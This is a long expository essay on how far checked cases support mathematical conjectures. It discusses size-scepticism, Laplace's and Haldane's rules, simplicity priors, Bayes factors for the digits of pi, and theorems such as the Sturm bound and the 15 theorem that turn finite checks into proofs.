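A second argument counts against s-scepticism. Divide the numbers into equal blocks, with all the small numbers in the first block. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.7 in the conjecture and would raise it only to 0.701 if the first block passed a check. Her credence that the first block will pass must then be 0.7/0.701, or about 0.9986. Her credence in the whole conjecture is the product of her credences that each block passes, given that the earlier ones have. If she found 249 later blocks more doubtful than the first, this product would fall below 0.7. So out of infinitely many blocks, the first must be among the 249 where she most expects a counterexample.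 That is an odd thing for an s-sceptic to believe, and Paseau advises size-sceptics to be u-sceptics instead. The argument assumes that she starts with some credence in the conjecture, and it concerns only where she expects a counterexample, which she may be wrong about.

### Small numbers as the harder test

In 2024 Baker gave up his scepticism but kept the claim that samples of small numbers are biased. He now thinks the bias makes the evidence stronger. Suppose we test a proposed limit on human strength by measuring 1,000 professional athletes. They do not represent the population, but if none exceeds the limit, this is better evidence for it than the same result from 1,000 people chosen at random. Baker argues that the numbers up to 1,000, which he calls *tiny*, are biased in the same way.

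One of Baker's reasons is that many of the properties mathematicians care about are concentrated among small numbers. There are 31 squares from 1 to 1,000, but beyond 250,000 there are runs of 1,000 consecutive numbers with no squares. If being a square could make a large number break some conjecture, a small square would probably have broken it already. But Baker overstates the point for primes by suggesting that stretches of 1,000 numbers without a prime soon become typical. Such stretches do occur near 10¹⁵, but the average stretch there contains about 29 primes, and the average does not fall to one until the numbers have about 435 digits.

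Small numbers also include most boundary cases (the smallest numbers with a given property), where general claims often fail. Goldbach's conjecture has to exclude 2, and the theorem that every number has a unique prime factorisation has to exclude 0 and 1. Finally, rare combinations of properties tend to occur among small numbers. The only even prime is 2, and the only squares among the Fibonacci numbers are 0, 1 and 144.

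Baker wants the checked cases to include both the first few numbers and several hundred more. The numbers from 0 to 10 are too few, since even "every odd number is prime or square" holds for all of them (it fails at 15). There are enough numbers from 11 to 1,000, but they leave out most of the boundary cases.

Baker's theory works well for conjectures that would fail because of something special about a single number, but it does not fit the most famous late failures. Pólya's conjecture, the Mertens conjecture and the race between π(x) and li(x) all concern running totals, so the number at which each first fails need not be special. Squares and boundary cases among the first thousand numbers are not especially likely to refute a claim about totals. Baker opens his paper with Pólya's conjecture and answers the obvious objection by saying that evidence can support a claim that turns out to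 be false. That is correct, but the early cases were also a weaker test of the conjecture than his theory suggests.

He recognises two kinds of exception himself. The first is a conjecture with very few cases among the tiny numbers, such as the claim that all perfect numbers are even. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and the only perfect numbers up to 1,000 are 6, 28 and 496. But the number of cases depends on how the claim is worded. The equivalent claim that no odd number is perfect has 500 cases in the same range.

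How much those 500 cases support the conjecture depends on whether they could easily have gone the other way. Paseau lists this conjecture among those whose early cases are easy, citing Pascal Ochem and Michaël Rao's 2012 proof that any odd perfect number is larger than 10¹⁵⁰⁰. That bound alone doesn't show that the early cases were easy, because Goldbach's conjecture also has a long run of successes. A better reason to call them easy is that small odd numbers have too few divisors. For every odd number up to 1,000 except 945, the divisors smaller than the number add up to less than the number itself. For 945 they add up to 975. A check of the first thousand numbers therefore stops just as some totals begin to exceed the number.

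Baker's other exception is a conjecture that large numbers are more likely to break. His example is that no number is the sum of two positive cubes in three different ways. The first counterexample is 87,539,319, which equals 167³ + 436³, 228³ + 423³ and 255³ + 414³. On average, larger numbers have fewer such representations, although he suggests they are likely to have more. Of the first thousand numbers, 41 are sums of two positive cubes, compared with fewer than one in 200 of the first million. The maximum number of representations does grow as more numbers are included. The first number with two is 1,729, so checking the numbers up to 1,000 for one with three barely tested the conjecture.

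For some conjectures, there is reason to think that the early cases are the most likely to fail. Adrien-Marie Legendre conjectured that there is always a prime between N² and (N + 1)². The prime number theorem suggests that this gap contains about N/ln N primes, which is 22 when N is 100 and 145 when N is 1,000. Goldbach's conjecture is similar, because larger even numbers tend to be sums of two primes in more ways. Paseau compares such a conjecture to a climber who has got past the steepest part of the mountain. This kind of argument must be made separately for each conjecture, and it seems more reliable than any general rule about small numbers.

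### What mathematicians say and do

G. H. Hardy and John Littlewood wrote in 1922 that there was "no reasonable doubt" about Goldbach's conjecture, and Hardy called the numerical evidence "overwhelming". In 1996, Javier Echeverría said that mathematicians were completely certain of the conjecture. Baker's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, cites these remarks and infers that mathematicians believe the conjecture because of the checked cases.

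By 1885 Desboves had checked Goldbach's conjecture up to 10,000. According to Echeverría, confidence in it rose dramatically around 1894, when Georg Cantor published a table that went only up to 1,000. The table showed in how many ways each even number is a sum of two primes, and these counts tended to rise as the numbers grew. Desboves had already checked every number in the table, so if it did raise confidence, it must have done so by showing how far the counts exceeded the minimum of one that the conjecture requires.

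The case for plain induction is better for the digits of pi. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* quotes Timothy Gowers, who thinks that probably all serious mathematicians believe each digit appears about a tenth of the time in the long run, although nobody has even an informal argument for it. The belief rests at least partly on the millions of computed digits, which show no bias.

Levy (2022), in *The price of mathematical scepticism*, rejects the inference altogether. He holds that only proof or intuition can justify a mathematical belief, and that inductive evidence never can, however strong. He applies this even to the first even number that nobody has yet checked for Goldbach's conjecture. He says that mathematicians throughout the ages have largely agreed with him. They have certainly agreed that checking cases is no substitute for proof, but Hardy and Littlewood's remark is hard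 to reconcile with his stronger view. Levy also treats belief as all-or-nothing, so a mathematician could accept his standard for belief and still bet heavily that the conjecture holds for the next even number.

Mathematicians' choices about research are perhaps better evidence of what they believe than their declarations. James Franklin asked in 1987 how professors pick out plausible unproved conjectures for their doctoral students if non-deductive methods are unreliable. Baker imagines a mathematician with two equally interesting conjectures, one checked up to 1,000 and the other for only a handful of numbers. It would surely make sense for her to try to prove the first. But a sceptic can agree without having any opinion about larger numbers, because the checks have at least ruled out any counterexample up to 1,000.

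Baker also argues that mathematicians would sample larger numbers at random if they thought that size bias weakened their evidence, and that they almost never do. He admits that they have other reasons for starting with the smallest numbers. Small numbers are easier to compute with, and a running total like Pólya's requires every earlier value. The practice isn't universal, either. When Jean-Marc Deshouillers, Herman te Riele and Yannick Saouter checked Goldbach's conjecture up to 10¹⁴ in 1998, they also tested separate blocks of much larger even numbers, the last just above 10³⁰⁰.

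### No contradiction so far

The same dispute arises over the foundations of mathematics. Almost all of mathematics can be carried out in set theory, whose standard axioms are called ZFC. If these axioms are inconsistent, meaning that they imply a contradiction, then they also imply every statement in the language of set theory, including the false ones. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove that ZFC is consistent, but then we need a reason to trust the stronger theory. Paseau concludes that direct evidence for the consistency of mathematics as a whole apparently has to be non-deductive.

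Nobody has derived a contradiction from ZFC in about a century of use, which is evidence that ZFC is consistent. Paseau collects opinions on this evidence. Hartry Field thinks somebody would probably have found a contradiction by now if there were one, while Waxman considers the justification "fairly weak". John Burgess stresses that mathematicians have worked with the axioms in "daring ways". John Mayberry gives considerable weight to set theorists' searches for contradictions in much stronger systems. Any contradiction in ZFC would also be a contradiction in a system that extends it, so those searches had more chances to succeed.

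A size-sceptic can object that every proof written so far is short compared with most possible proofs. Paseau doubts that size matters as much for proofs as it does for numbers. Numbers have a fixed order, but proofs can be ordered in many ways. Ordering them by code number is arbitrary. Ordering them by length is more natural, but longer proofs are not clearly more likely to lead to contradictions in the way that larger numbers are less likely to be prime. If proofs are ordered by the axioms they use, what we can conclude from the written ones depends on which axioms we already distrust. Someone suspicious of the axiom of infinity, for example, will learn little from proofs that avoid it.

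Another difference from Goldbach's conjecture is that nobody has gone through all the proofs in ZFC up to some length. Mathematicians have written the proofs that interested them, so even a fairly short contradiction might have escaped notice. On the other hand, they have deliberately explored the extreme cases, where contradictions have turned up before. Frege's own system was inconsistent. In 1902, nine years after the first volume appeared, Bertrand Russell showed this with a derivation that takes only a few lines, using the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

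Levy rejects the argument from experience here too, and cites a comparison by Joel David Hamkins. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, many clever people had tried and failed to refute its negation. The negation was inconsistent with the axioms, but showing this took more than three centuries and a great deal of new mathematics. How much a century without contradictions should reassure us depends on whether a contradiction in ZFC would be as easy to derive as Russell's paradox or as hard as Wiles's proof, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

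## How probable can finite evidence make a universal claim?

Probability theory can measure how much checked cases support a universal claim, but only after someone has decided how likely the same run of successes would be if the claim were false, and different decisions lead to very different answers.

### Laplace's rule

In 1774 Pierre-Simon Laplace supposed that each case succeeds with some fixed but unknown probability θ, and that every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The probability of N successes in a row is then the average of θᴺ over all these values, which is 1/(N + 1). Dividing the probability of N + m successes by the probability of N gives the chance that the next m cases succeed after N have done so:

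(N + 1)/(N + m + 1)

For one further case this is (N + 1)/(N + 2), known as the rule of succession. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, recounts that Laplace believed the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days, and so put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

The rule gives sensible answers when m, the number of further cases, is small compared with N. After a million successes, the chance that the next thousand cases all succeed is about 99.9%. But this chance falls toward zero as m grows, so the rule assigns probability zero to a claim about infinitely many cases, however large N is. Goldbach's conjecture has held in about 2 × 10¹⁸ tested cases, and the rule gives it only an even chance of holding in all of the next 2 × 10¹⁸.

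Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace the long dissatisfaction with this result. Augustus De Morgan calculated in 1847 that if 100 cases have succeeded and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the remaining cases succeeding. He thought the rule gave only a minimum probability, which other knowledge could raise. Harold Jeffreys complained that it "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". Others accepted that universal laws have a probability of zero. According to *Resolving the induction problem* (2020), Karl Popper held that no observations could change this, and Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic also gives every universal law a degree of confirmation of zero.

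Laplace's model gives a universal claim probability zero because the claim requires θ to be exactly 1, and a uniform prior over the values from 0 to 1 gives any single value probability zero. Evidence cannot raise that probability, because updating only multiplies it. The model can still strongly support weaker claims. After 10,000 successes, for example, the probability that θ is at least 0.999 is about 0.99995. But if θ is a long-run frequency, even θ = 1 would not rule out exceptions, since exceptions as rare as the powers of ten would leave the frequency at 1.

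### Giving the exact law its own prior

Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed in 1921 that a general law should have some prior probability of its own, and J. B. S. Haldane worked out a specific rule in 1932. Let p be the prior credence that the law holds without exception, and spread the remaining 1 − p uniformly over θ as Laplace did. If the law is true, N successes are certain. If it is false, they have probability 1/(N + 1). The credence in the law after N successes is therefore

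p/(p + (1 − p)/(N + 1)).

Someone who starts with a credence of 0.01 in the law and sees 1,000 successes should end with a credence of about 0.91. Haldane's rule also improves predictions about a limited number of further cases. After ten successes, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/2 that the next eleven cases all succeed, while Haldane's gives 23/24 if the law started at even odds.

With this formula, any positive prior approaches 1 after enough successes, as Wrinch and Jeffreys wanted, but in arithmetic it does so much too fast. Pólya's conjecture holds for every number from 2 to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one. If someone gave the conjecture even odds and then checked every number before the failure, the formula would give a chance of about one in 900 million that the conjecture was false, and about one in 8 × 10¹⁷ that it would fail at the very next number.

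The formula went wrong because it treats the cases as *exchangeable*: the probability of a series of successes and failures depends only on how many there are of each, not on their order. Draws from a well-mixed bag are exchangeable. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who regards an infinite sequence as exchangeable must predict it as if it came from tossing a coin of unknown bias, which is Laplace's set-up with some prior over the bias.

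The order of the numbers matters. The lead in Pólya's count changes by only one at each step, so when the lead is 20,000, the next 20,000 successes are guaranteed and add no evidence. Goldbach's conjecture gets easier to satisfy as the numbers grow, so a case near 10¹⁸ is not interchangeable with a case near 10.

The uniform spread also favors the law, because under it most false claims would fail often and early. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a more general version in which N successes multiply the odds on the law by N/α + 1, where a larger α makes false claims fail less often. With α = 1, a thousand successes multiply the odds by 1,001. With α = 1,000, a false claim fails about once in a thousand cases on average, and the same successes only double the odds.

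### Where would a counterexample be?

Suppose a claim with prior credence p is checked in all cases up to some limit, and no counterexample is found. Let S be the probability that the first counterexample lies beyond the limit if the claim is false. The credence after the check is then p/(p + (1 − p)S), which depends on the false alternatives only through S. Haldane's rule is the special case in which S = 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of cases checked.

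Suppose instead that a false claim has its first counterexample beyond 10ᵈ with probability 1/(1 + d). Half of all false claims then fail by 10, two-thirds by 100 and three-quarters by 1,000, but one in 19 survives to 10¹⁸. From even odds, the credence after a check up to 10ᵈ is (1 + d)/(2 + d):

| Checked up to | Credence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.667 |
| 1,000 | 0.800 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.950 |
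| 10¹⁹ | 0.952 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.990 |

Extending the check from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ adds nine times as many cases as have already been checked, but raises the credence by about 0.002. A person who started at 0.01 would reach only 0.16 after the check to 10¹⁸. She would have to check up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to reach 0.91, the credence that Haldane's rule gives after a thousand cases.

How much a check supports a conjecture therefore depends on where we would expect a counterexample, and hardly at all on the number of cases checked. The second model suits a conjecture when we know only that false conjectures sometimes fail very late. It is probably too cautious for Goldbach's conjecture, because a late failure is less likely than an early one. It may not be cautious enough for a claim like Mertens's, where the oscillations that could produce a counterexample vary with the logarithm of x.

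Mathematicians sometimes have a reason to look for a counterexample in a particular region. Franklin's *Non-Deductive Logic in Mathematics* describes how D. H. Lehmer and others found zeros of the zeta function that were nearly counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis, including an extremely close case near the 13,400,000th zero. This suggested that a real counterexample, if there was one, would probably turn up soon. The millions of zeros computed next were therefore a more serious test than their number alone would indicate, and all of them were on the critical line.

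### Many rules, one set of values

The two models compare a claim with its negation, but a negation covers endlessly many rival rules. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The doubling rule is 2ⁿ⁻¹, and

2ⁿ⁻¹ + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)/120

gives the same five values for every c, because the added term is zero from n = 1 to n = 5. The sixth value is 32 + c, which can be anything. With c = −1 the sixth value is 31, the number of regions in the circle, but the seventh is 58, where the circle has 57. Adding more terms of this kind would let a rule fit any finite list and then go wherever one liked. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*: the data do not determine the rule.

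Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects the next ones to be blue. *On the Use of Pseudo-Empirical Induction in Mathematics* (MacCartney, 1990) gives an arithmetical version. Slightly simplified, an even number is "gase" if it is the sum of two primes, except that 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is gase only if it is *not* such a sum. Every even number above 2 checked so far is gase. So the evidence for "all even numbers above 2 are gase" is exactly as good as the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture, and the two claims cannot both be true. Calculating whether 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is the sum of two primes could rule out this rival, but there would be a similar one for every even number still unchecked.

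Goodman's answer was that we may generalize using words that people have often used successfully in earlier predictions, as they have used "green" and not "grue". MacCartney found that this hardly helps Goldbach's conjecture, because people have seldom used "sum of two primes" to predict anything else. Goodman's answer would also make the history of language determine which conjecture is better, which is hard to accept for claims about numbers.

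In Bayesian terms, rival hypotheses that predict the same data keep the same relative odds however much data arrives. Anyone who prefers Goldbach's conjecture to its gase version must therefore have preferred it before the checking began. The second model already contains such a preference, since it divides the probability that a claim is false among the possible locations of the first exception.

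### Preferring short programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general prior that favours simple rules. A rule's complexity K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and its prior weight is 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The program for a rule with an arbitrary exception must also specify the exception, which takes about 3,300 bits for a typical 1,000-digit number.

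Hutter gives a bound on this method's total error. Suppose a 100-bit program produces the sequence, and at each step we note how far the predicted probability of the true next value falls short of 1. Over the entire infinite sequence, these shortfalls add up to at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69. The method can therefore give the true next value a probability below one half at most 138 times. The bound does not restrict when these mistakes happen, so one may still come after a billion correct predictions.

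The prior also gives some support to the second model. Hutter cites a bound that gives a number n a weight of at least 1/(n(log n)²), up to a constant factor. Adding these lower bounds for all numbers beyond 10ᵈ gives roughly 1/d. If the weight of n is the chance that the first counterexample is n, then the chance that it lies beyond 10ᵈ shrinks no faster than 1/d. It shrinks more slowly, because some very large numbers, such as 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, have short programs.

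Late exceptions in mathematics often have short programs too. The 52-digit number at which n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9 first share a factor looks arbitrary, but a program of a few lines would find it, given enough time, by trying each n in turn. A simplicity prior rightly counts against gase as a rival to Goldbach's conjecture, but it helps much less in deciding whether the conjecture has an exception that follows from the short definitions of "even" and "prime".

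Solomonoff's prior depends on K, which nobody can compute in general. Finding the shortest program for a sequence requires knowing which shorter programs ever stop running. Anyone who could always tell whether a program stops could settle Goldbach's conjecture by checking a program that searches for a counterexample. A bounded reasoner can therefore use only approximations, and must test whether short programs predict well. K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters K by no more than a fixed amount, which is unimportant for very long sequences but may determine the prediction for a sequence of ten terms.

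### The digits of pi and three other numbers

The older methods are better suited to predicting frequencies. In *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation in Experimental Mathematics*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2016) counted how often each digit occurs in the first 100 million decimal digits of pi, e, the square root of 2 and the natural logarithm of 2. To measure the evidence that the ten digits occur equally often in the long run, they used a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another.

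The result depends on the prior assumed for unequal frequencies, so they tried three. The first made every combination of the ten digit frequencies equally likely. The second favoured frequencies close to a tenth, as if one had already seen 49 of each digit. The third was an equal mixture of a prior that favours similar frequencies and a prior under which one digit tends to dominate.

| Number | Factor against any combination | Factor against near-equal frequencies | Factor against the mixture |
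|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 1.86 × 10³⁰ | 1.92 × 10²² | 1.41 × 10²⁷ |
| e | 2.61 × 10³⁰ | 2.69 × 10²² | 1.97 × 10²⁷ |
| square root of 2 | 7.29 × 10³⁰ | 7.52 × 10²² | 5.52 × 10²⁷ |
| ln 2 | 7.58 × 10²⁹ | 7.81 × 10²¹ | 5.73 × 10²⁶ |

With a trillion digits of pi, the first two factors rise to 3.65 × 10⁴⁶ and 4.07 × 10³⁸. The method can also detect unequal frequencies. In simulations where one digit had a frequency of 0.11 instead of 0.10, a million digits gave an average factor above 10²¹⁴ *against* equality.

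At some points between 82,100 and 254,000 digits of e, a conventional significance test rejects equal digit frequencies at the usual 5% level, even though the Bayes factors strongly favour them. The test considers only how rarely equal frequencies would produce counts so uneven. The Bayes factor also takes into account how often the alternative would produce those counts, and a vague alternative usually would not produce them more often than equal frequencies would.

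These numbers are enormous, but the study covers only single digits, not the longer blocks that normality also concerns. The repeating decimal 0.012345678901234567890… would get the highest possible factor, although it is a fraction whose every digit is predictable. The calculation also treats the digits as draws with fixed probabilities, so it does not address the possibility that those probabilities change further along. Franklin calls a number "prue" if its digits are random for the first million places and all 6 afterwards. If the change came after the last computed digit instead, the computed digits would be just as probable under this hypothesis as under equal frequencies forever, and the Bayes factor between the two would be 1.

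The digits of pi never turn into an endless string of 6s, because pi is irrational. A subtler change, in which 7s slowly become rarer beyond some distant point, is harder to rule out. The argument against it, that nothing in the definition of pi suggests such a point, is a judgement about priors.

### Pólya's patterns and Corfield's examples

Pólya, whose own conjecture held for so many cases before it failed, also wrote the best-known account of how mathematicians reason without proof, *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). He thought probability theory could show whether evidence should raise or lower a person's confidence, but that the size of the change depends on the person. Confirming a consequence of a conjecture makes the conjecture more credible, especially if the consequence was otherwise unlikely.

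Pólya did sketch one numerical example. Euler's formula states that a solid with flat faces and no dents or holes satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. The icosahedron satisfies it, since 12 − 30 + 20 = 2. Pólya reckoned that about one in 60 triples of numbers from 1 to 30 would satisfy the formula by chance, and concluded that the icosahedron made the formula about 60 times more probable. Corfield, in *Bayesianism in Mathematics* (2001), finds two mistakes. One is that the factor should multiply the odds, because multiplying the probability could give a value above 1. If the initial credence is 0.1, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 7:1, a credence of 0.87.

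Pólya's other mistake was to compare the formula with a rival hypothesis that ignores basic constraints on solids. At least three edges meet at each corner and each edge has two ends, so E must be at least one and a half times V, and the same bound holds for F. A solid also needs at least four corners and four faces. Among the triples that meet these conditions with no number above 30, about one in 23 satisfies Euler's formula, so the success raises the odds in the formula's favor by much less than a factor of 60.

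A few cases can still be very strong evidence. John McKay noticed that 196,884, a coefficient in the expansion of a function from the nineteenth-century study of curves, is one more than 196,883, the smallest dimension, apart from a trivial 1, in which an immense algebraic structure called the monster group can act. People told him he was "talking nonsense". But the next coefficient, 21,493,760, is 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1, where 21,296,876 is the monster's next dimension, and later coefficients were similar sums. Corfield reports that three or four such sums made mathematicians nearly certain of a connection, which Richard Borcherds later found. Pierre de Fermat conjectured that 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is always prime after five successes, but the sixth case is divisible by 641. His evidence was weaker because primes are common among small numbers, whereas unrelated theories rarely produce matching eight-digit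 numbers.

Corfield also suggests splitting the credence in the Riemann hypothesis into two factors: the credence that the proportion of zeros on the critical line is 1, and the credence that there are no exceptions given that it is. The billions of computed zeros could bring the first factor close to 1 without raising the second much. The second depends on how often patterns of this kind have exceptions, and on other evidence, such as André Weil's and Pierre Deligne's proofs of similar statements in geometry.

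In *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy*, Nappo, Cangiotti and Sisti (2022) model this last kind of evidence with a third claim, that the zeros behave alike in the two fields. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in this claim, and would have a credence in the Riemann hypothesis of 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.5 if it were false, so 0.7 overall. If a proof of the geometrical statement is twice as likely when the fields are alike, then news of the proof raises their credence in the claim to 2/3 and their credence in the Riemann hypothesis to about 0.77. These numbers are only an illustration, and a mathematician who saw no likeness between the fields would get no increase.

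### Are such credences incoherent or arbitrary?

All these calculations give intermediate credences to statements that may be provable or refutable, which the ordinary rules of probability forbid. Nappo and colleagues review two attempts to relax the rules. Daniel Garber treated "A implies B" as a statement with no inner structure, so that a person could be unsure of it. Ellery Eells objected that the person must still be certain of every tautology, including some that are extremely hard to recognise. Haim Gaifman applied probabilities only to a limited set of statements linked by short deductions. Kenny Easwaran objected that this does not allow a mathematician to doubt her own proof after following every step, though such doubt is sometimes sensible.

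Franklin argues that evidence can support a conclusion in more than one way at once. Before the Greeks had geometry, a person could infer from measurements that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. The later proof added a deductive link between evidence and conclusion, but it did not make the earlier inference a bad one. This is a persuasive defence of the inference, but it does not justify giving the conclusion a probability below 1. Franklin keeps the usual axioms of probability, under which a conclusion has probability 1 given evidence that implies it, whether or not anyone has noticed the implication.

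Nappo and colleagues add that it sometimes seems irrational to stay unsure of something one is in a position to prove. Corfield, drawing on Ian Hacking, has a good answer. A person who bets on a digit of pi when she could look it up by pressing a key is at fault for not pressing it, but she has done nothing wrong if the calculation would take a century. Her fault is ignoring information she could easily get, as it would be if she bet on the weather without looking out of the window. This standard permits credences such as one in ten for a distant digit, but it does not specify how credences should fit together. The betting requirement that defines a logical inductor is one proposal for that.

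The objection that the prior is arbitrary is harder to answer. Hutter points out that a prior that is uniform in θ is not uniform in its square root, so knowing nothing about θ does not determine which prior to use. Switching to a uniform prior on the square root makes little difference here. A false claim then survives N cases with probability 1/(2N + 1), and the person who started at 0.01 and saw 1,000 successes ends at 0.95 instead of 0.91. But if she expects counterexamples to be spread out as in the second model, the same starting credence and check up to 1,000 leave her at 0.04. She cannot use a general principle of ignorance to choose between 0.91 and 0.04. She would have to know something about the conjecture, such as whether its cases get easier as the numbers grow.

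## When do finitely many values settle the whole claim?

A mathematician can sometimes work out how many cases of a claim she has to check to prove it. If they all hold, the claim is proved and her prior no longer matters. To find that number, she needs a theorem that limits how complicated the object behind the values can be, so that any two different objects of the permitted kind must differ somewhere within a known number of initial values.

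### Counting the roots of a polynomial

The simplest such theorem is about polynomials, expressions like n² + 3n − 5, whose degree is the highest power that occurs. Two polynomials of degree at most d that agree at d + 1 points are equal everywhere. This is because their difference has degree at most d and is zero at d + 1 points. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has a factor n − a for each point a where it is zero, so d + 1 such points would give it degree at least d + 1. The difference must therefore be zero everywhere.

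The formula 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 can be proved by checking three values of n. The right side is a polynomial of degree 2. A general theorem states that summing the values of a polynomial of degree k from 1 to n gives a polynomial in n of degree k + 1. The terms 1, 2, 3, … are the values of a polynomial of degree 1, so the left side also has degree 2. Two polynomials of degree 2 that agree at three points are equal, and both sides are 1, 3 and 6 at n = 1, 2 and 3, so the formula holds for every n. Without the theorem about degree, the three checks would prove the formula only for those three values of n.

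The regions of a circle show how much a degree bound adds. Counting lines and crossings gives their number as a polynomial of degree 4 in n. Only one polynomial of degree at most 4 takes the first five values, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, so the bound excludes every other rule that fits them, including doubling. Taking differences repeatedly gives 1, 2, 4, 8, then 1, 2, 4, then 1, 2, and finally 1. This last difference is constant for a polynomial of degree 4, so adding back up gives 3, 7, 15 and then 31 for the sixth value. Anyone who knew the degree could have predicted 31 from the five values that led others to expect 32. The same method gives 57 for the seventh value.

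That last exclusion depends on the bound on the degree. Five values cannot prove that a sequence comes from a polynomial of degree 4, because any five values fit some polynomial of degree at most 4. The bound has to come from an argument about the object, as it did for the circle.

### The Sturm bound

Number theorists use a similar method with *modular forms*, which are highly symmetric functions of a complex variable. A modular form can be written as a series a₀ + a₁q + a₂q² + …, and the coefficients often count something. Two whole numbers, the weight k and the level N, describe its symmetry.

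For modular forms of weight k on Γ₀(N), the usual symmetry group of level N, the Sturm bound is km/12, where m is N multiplied by (1 + 1/p) for each prime p that divides N. If two such forms have the same coefficients aₙ for every n up to this bound, then all their coefficients are the same. The bound is named after Jacob Sturm, who in 1987 proved a version for the remainders of coefficients on division by a prime.

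The reason is similar to the one for polynomials. A modular form that is not zero everywhere has exactly km/12 zeros, suitably counted. If its series began with more than km/12 zero coefficients, it would have too many zeros at the single point q = 0.

Carl Jacobi's formula gives the number of ways to write n as a sum of four squares of integers, counting different orders and signs separately, as 8 times the sum of the divisors of n that are not multiples of 4. For n = 1 there are 8 ways, because the 1 can go in any of four places and can be the square of 1 or −1. The counts are the coefficients of one modular form of weight 2 and level 4, and the formula gives the coefficients of another, with a₀ = 1 in both. Here m is 4 × 3/2 = 6, so km/12 is 1, and comparing a₀ and a₁ is enough to prove the formula for every n. Both series have a₀ = 1 and a₁ = 8. Most of the proof consists of showing that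 both series are modular forms of this kind.

The bound grows with the weight and the level, but a computer can usually check every value up to it. For weight 2 and level 1,000, the bound is 300.

### Fifteen values

A *quadratic form* is a polynomial whose terms all have degree 2, such as x² + y² + z² + w². It represents a number if some choice of whole numbers for the variables, including zero and negative ones, gives that number. In 1993 John Conway and William Schneeberger proved that some quadratic forms need only fifteen checks:

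*If a positive definite quadratic form with an integer matrix represents every whole number from 1 to 15, it represents every positive whole number.*

"Positive definite" means that the form is positive unless all its variables are zero. "With an integer matrix" means that its coefficients are integers and that those of mixed terms, such as xy, are even. The form can have any number of variables.

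Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770 that every positive whole number is a sum of four squares. With the 15 theorem, we can prove this by checking only the numbers up to 15, writing 7 as 4 + 1 + 1 + 1, 15 as 9 + 4 + 1 + 1, and so on. Checking up to 14 is not enough for every form, because x² + 2y² + 5z² + 5w² represents every positive whole number except 15. Srinivasa Ramanujan mistakenly included this form in a list of those that represent every positive whole number.

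Manjul Bhargava's simpler proof, published in 2000, shows why a short check is enough. A form that represents everything must represent 1, so it contains a copy of x². The smallest number that x² misses is 2, so the form must also contain something that supplies 2, and there are essentially two ways to do this, x² + y² and x² + 2y². The smallest numbers these miss are 3 and 5, respectively. Repeating this step produces a branching tree of forms, and every branch ends after at most five variables with a form that misses nothing. Throughout the tree, the smallest missing number is always one of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 14 and 15. A form that represents these nine numbers must therefore contain one of the forms at the ends of the branches, so it represents everything.

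If we allow odd coefficients for the mixed terms, the limit rises from 15 to 290. Bhargava and Jonathan Hanke wrote a proof that relies on large computations, but by 2026 no journal had published it, and their code was no longer at the address they gave. Anyone who uses the 290 theorem to turn a finite check into a proof therefore also relies on a computation that is harder to repeat than the check.

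### Three primes

In the examples so far, a single theorem covers every case once the check is complete. A mathematician can also prove a claim for all numbers above some bound and check the rest by computer. The three-prime version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, was proved this way.

The three-prime version of Goldbach's conjecture is easier than the usual one and follows from it, because subtracting 3 from an odd number greater than 5 leaves an even number greater than 2. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved the three-prime version for all odd numbers above some constant C. Paseau notes that, by some accounts, Vinogradov had no value for C at first. Without one, a mathematician knows that only finitely many cases remain but not where they end, so checking cases can't finish the proof. One of the first values found for C was 3^(3¹⁵),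 which has nearly seven million digits. This put a known limit on the remaining cases, but there were too many for any computer to check.

Vinogradov's method estimates a weighted count of the ways to write n as a sum of three primes. *The ternary Goldbach problem* (2015) explains that if the main part of the estimate is larger than the greatest possible error, there must be at least one way. For small n the possible error is too large for this to work, so progress meant finding tighter limits on the error. In *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true* (2013), Harald Helfgott completed the proof with an argument that works for every odd number above 10²⁷.

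Even 10²⁷ is far too large for a program that tries the odd numbers one by one. Helfgott and Platt (2013), in *Numerical Verification of the Ternary Goldbach Conjecture up to 8.875e30*, describe a shortcut. The record check of Goldbach's conjecture had already covered every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸. If n is a larger odd number and p is a prime such that n − p is an even number in that range, then n − p is a sum of two primes and n is a sum of three. A "ladder" of primes with no gap wider than about 4 × 10¹⁸ supplies a suitable p for every such n up to just beyond its top. To reach 8.875 × 10³⁰, the ladder needs a little over two trillion primes, while there are more than 4 × 10³⁰ odd numbers to cover.

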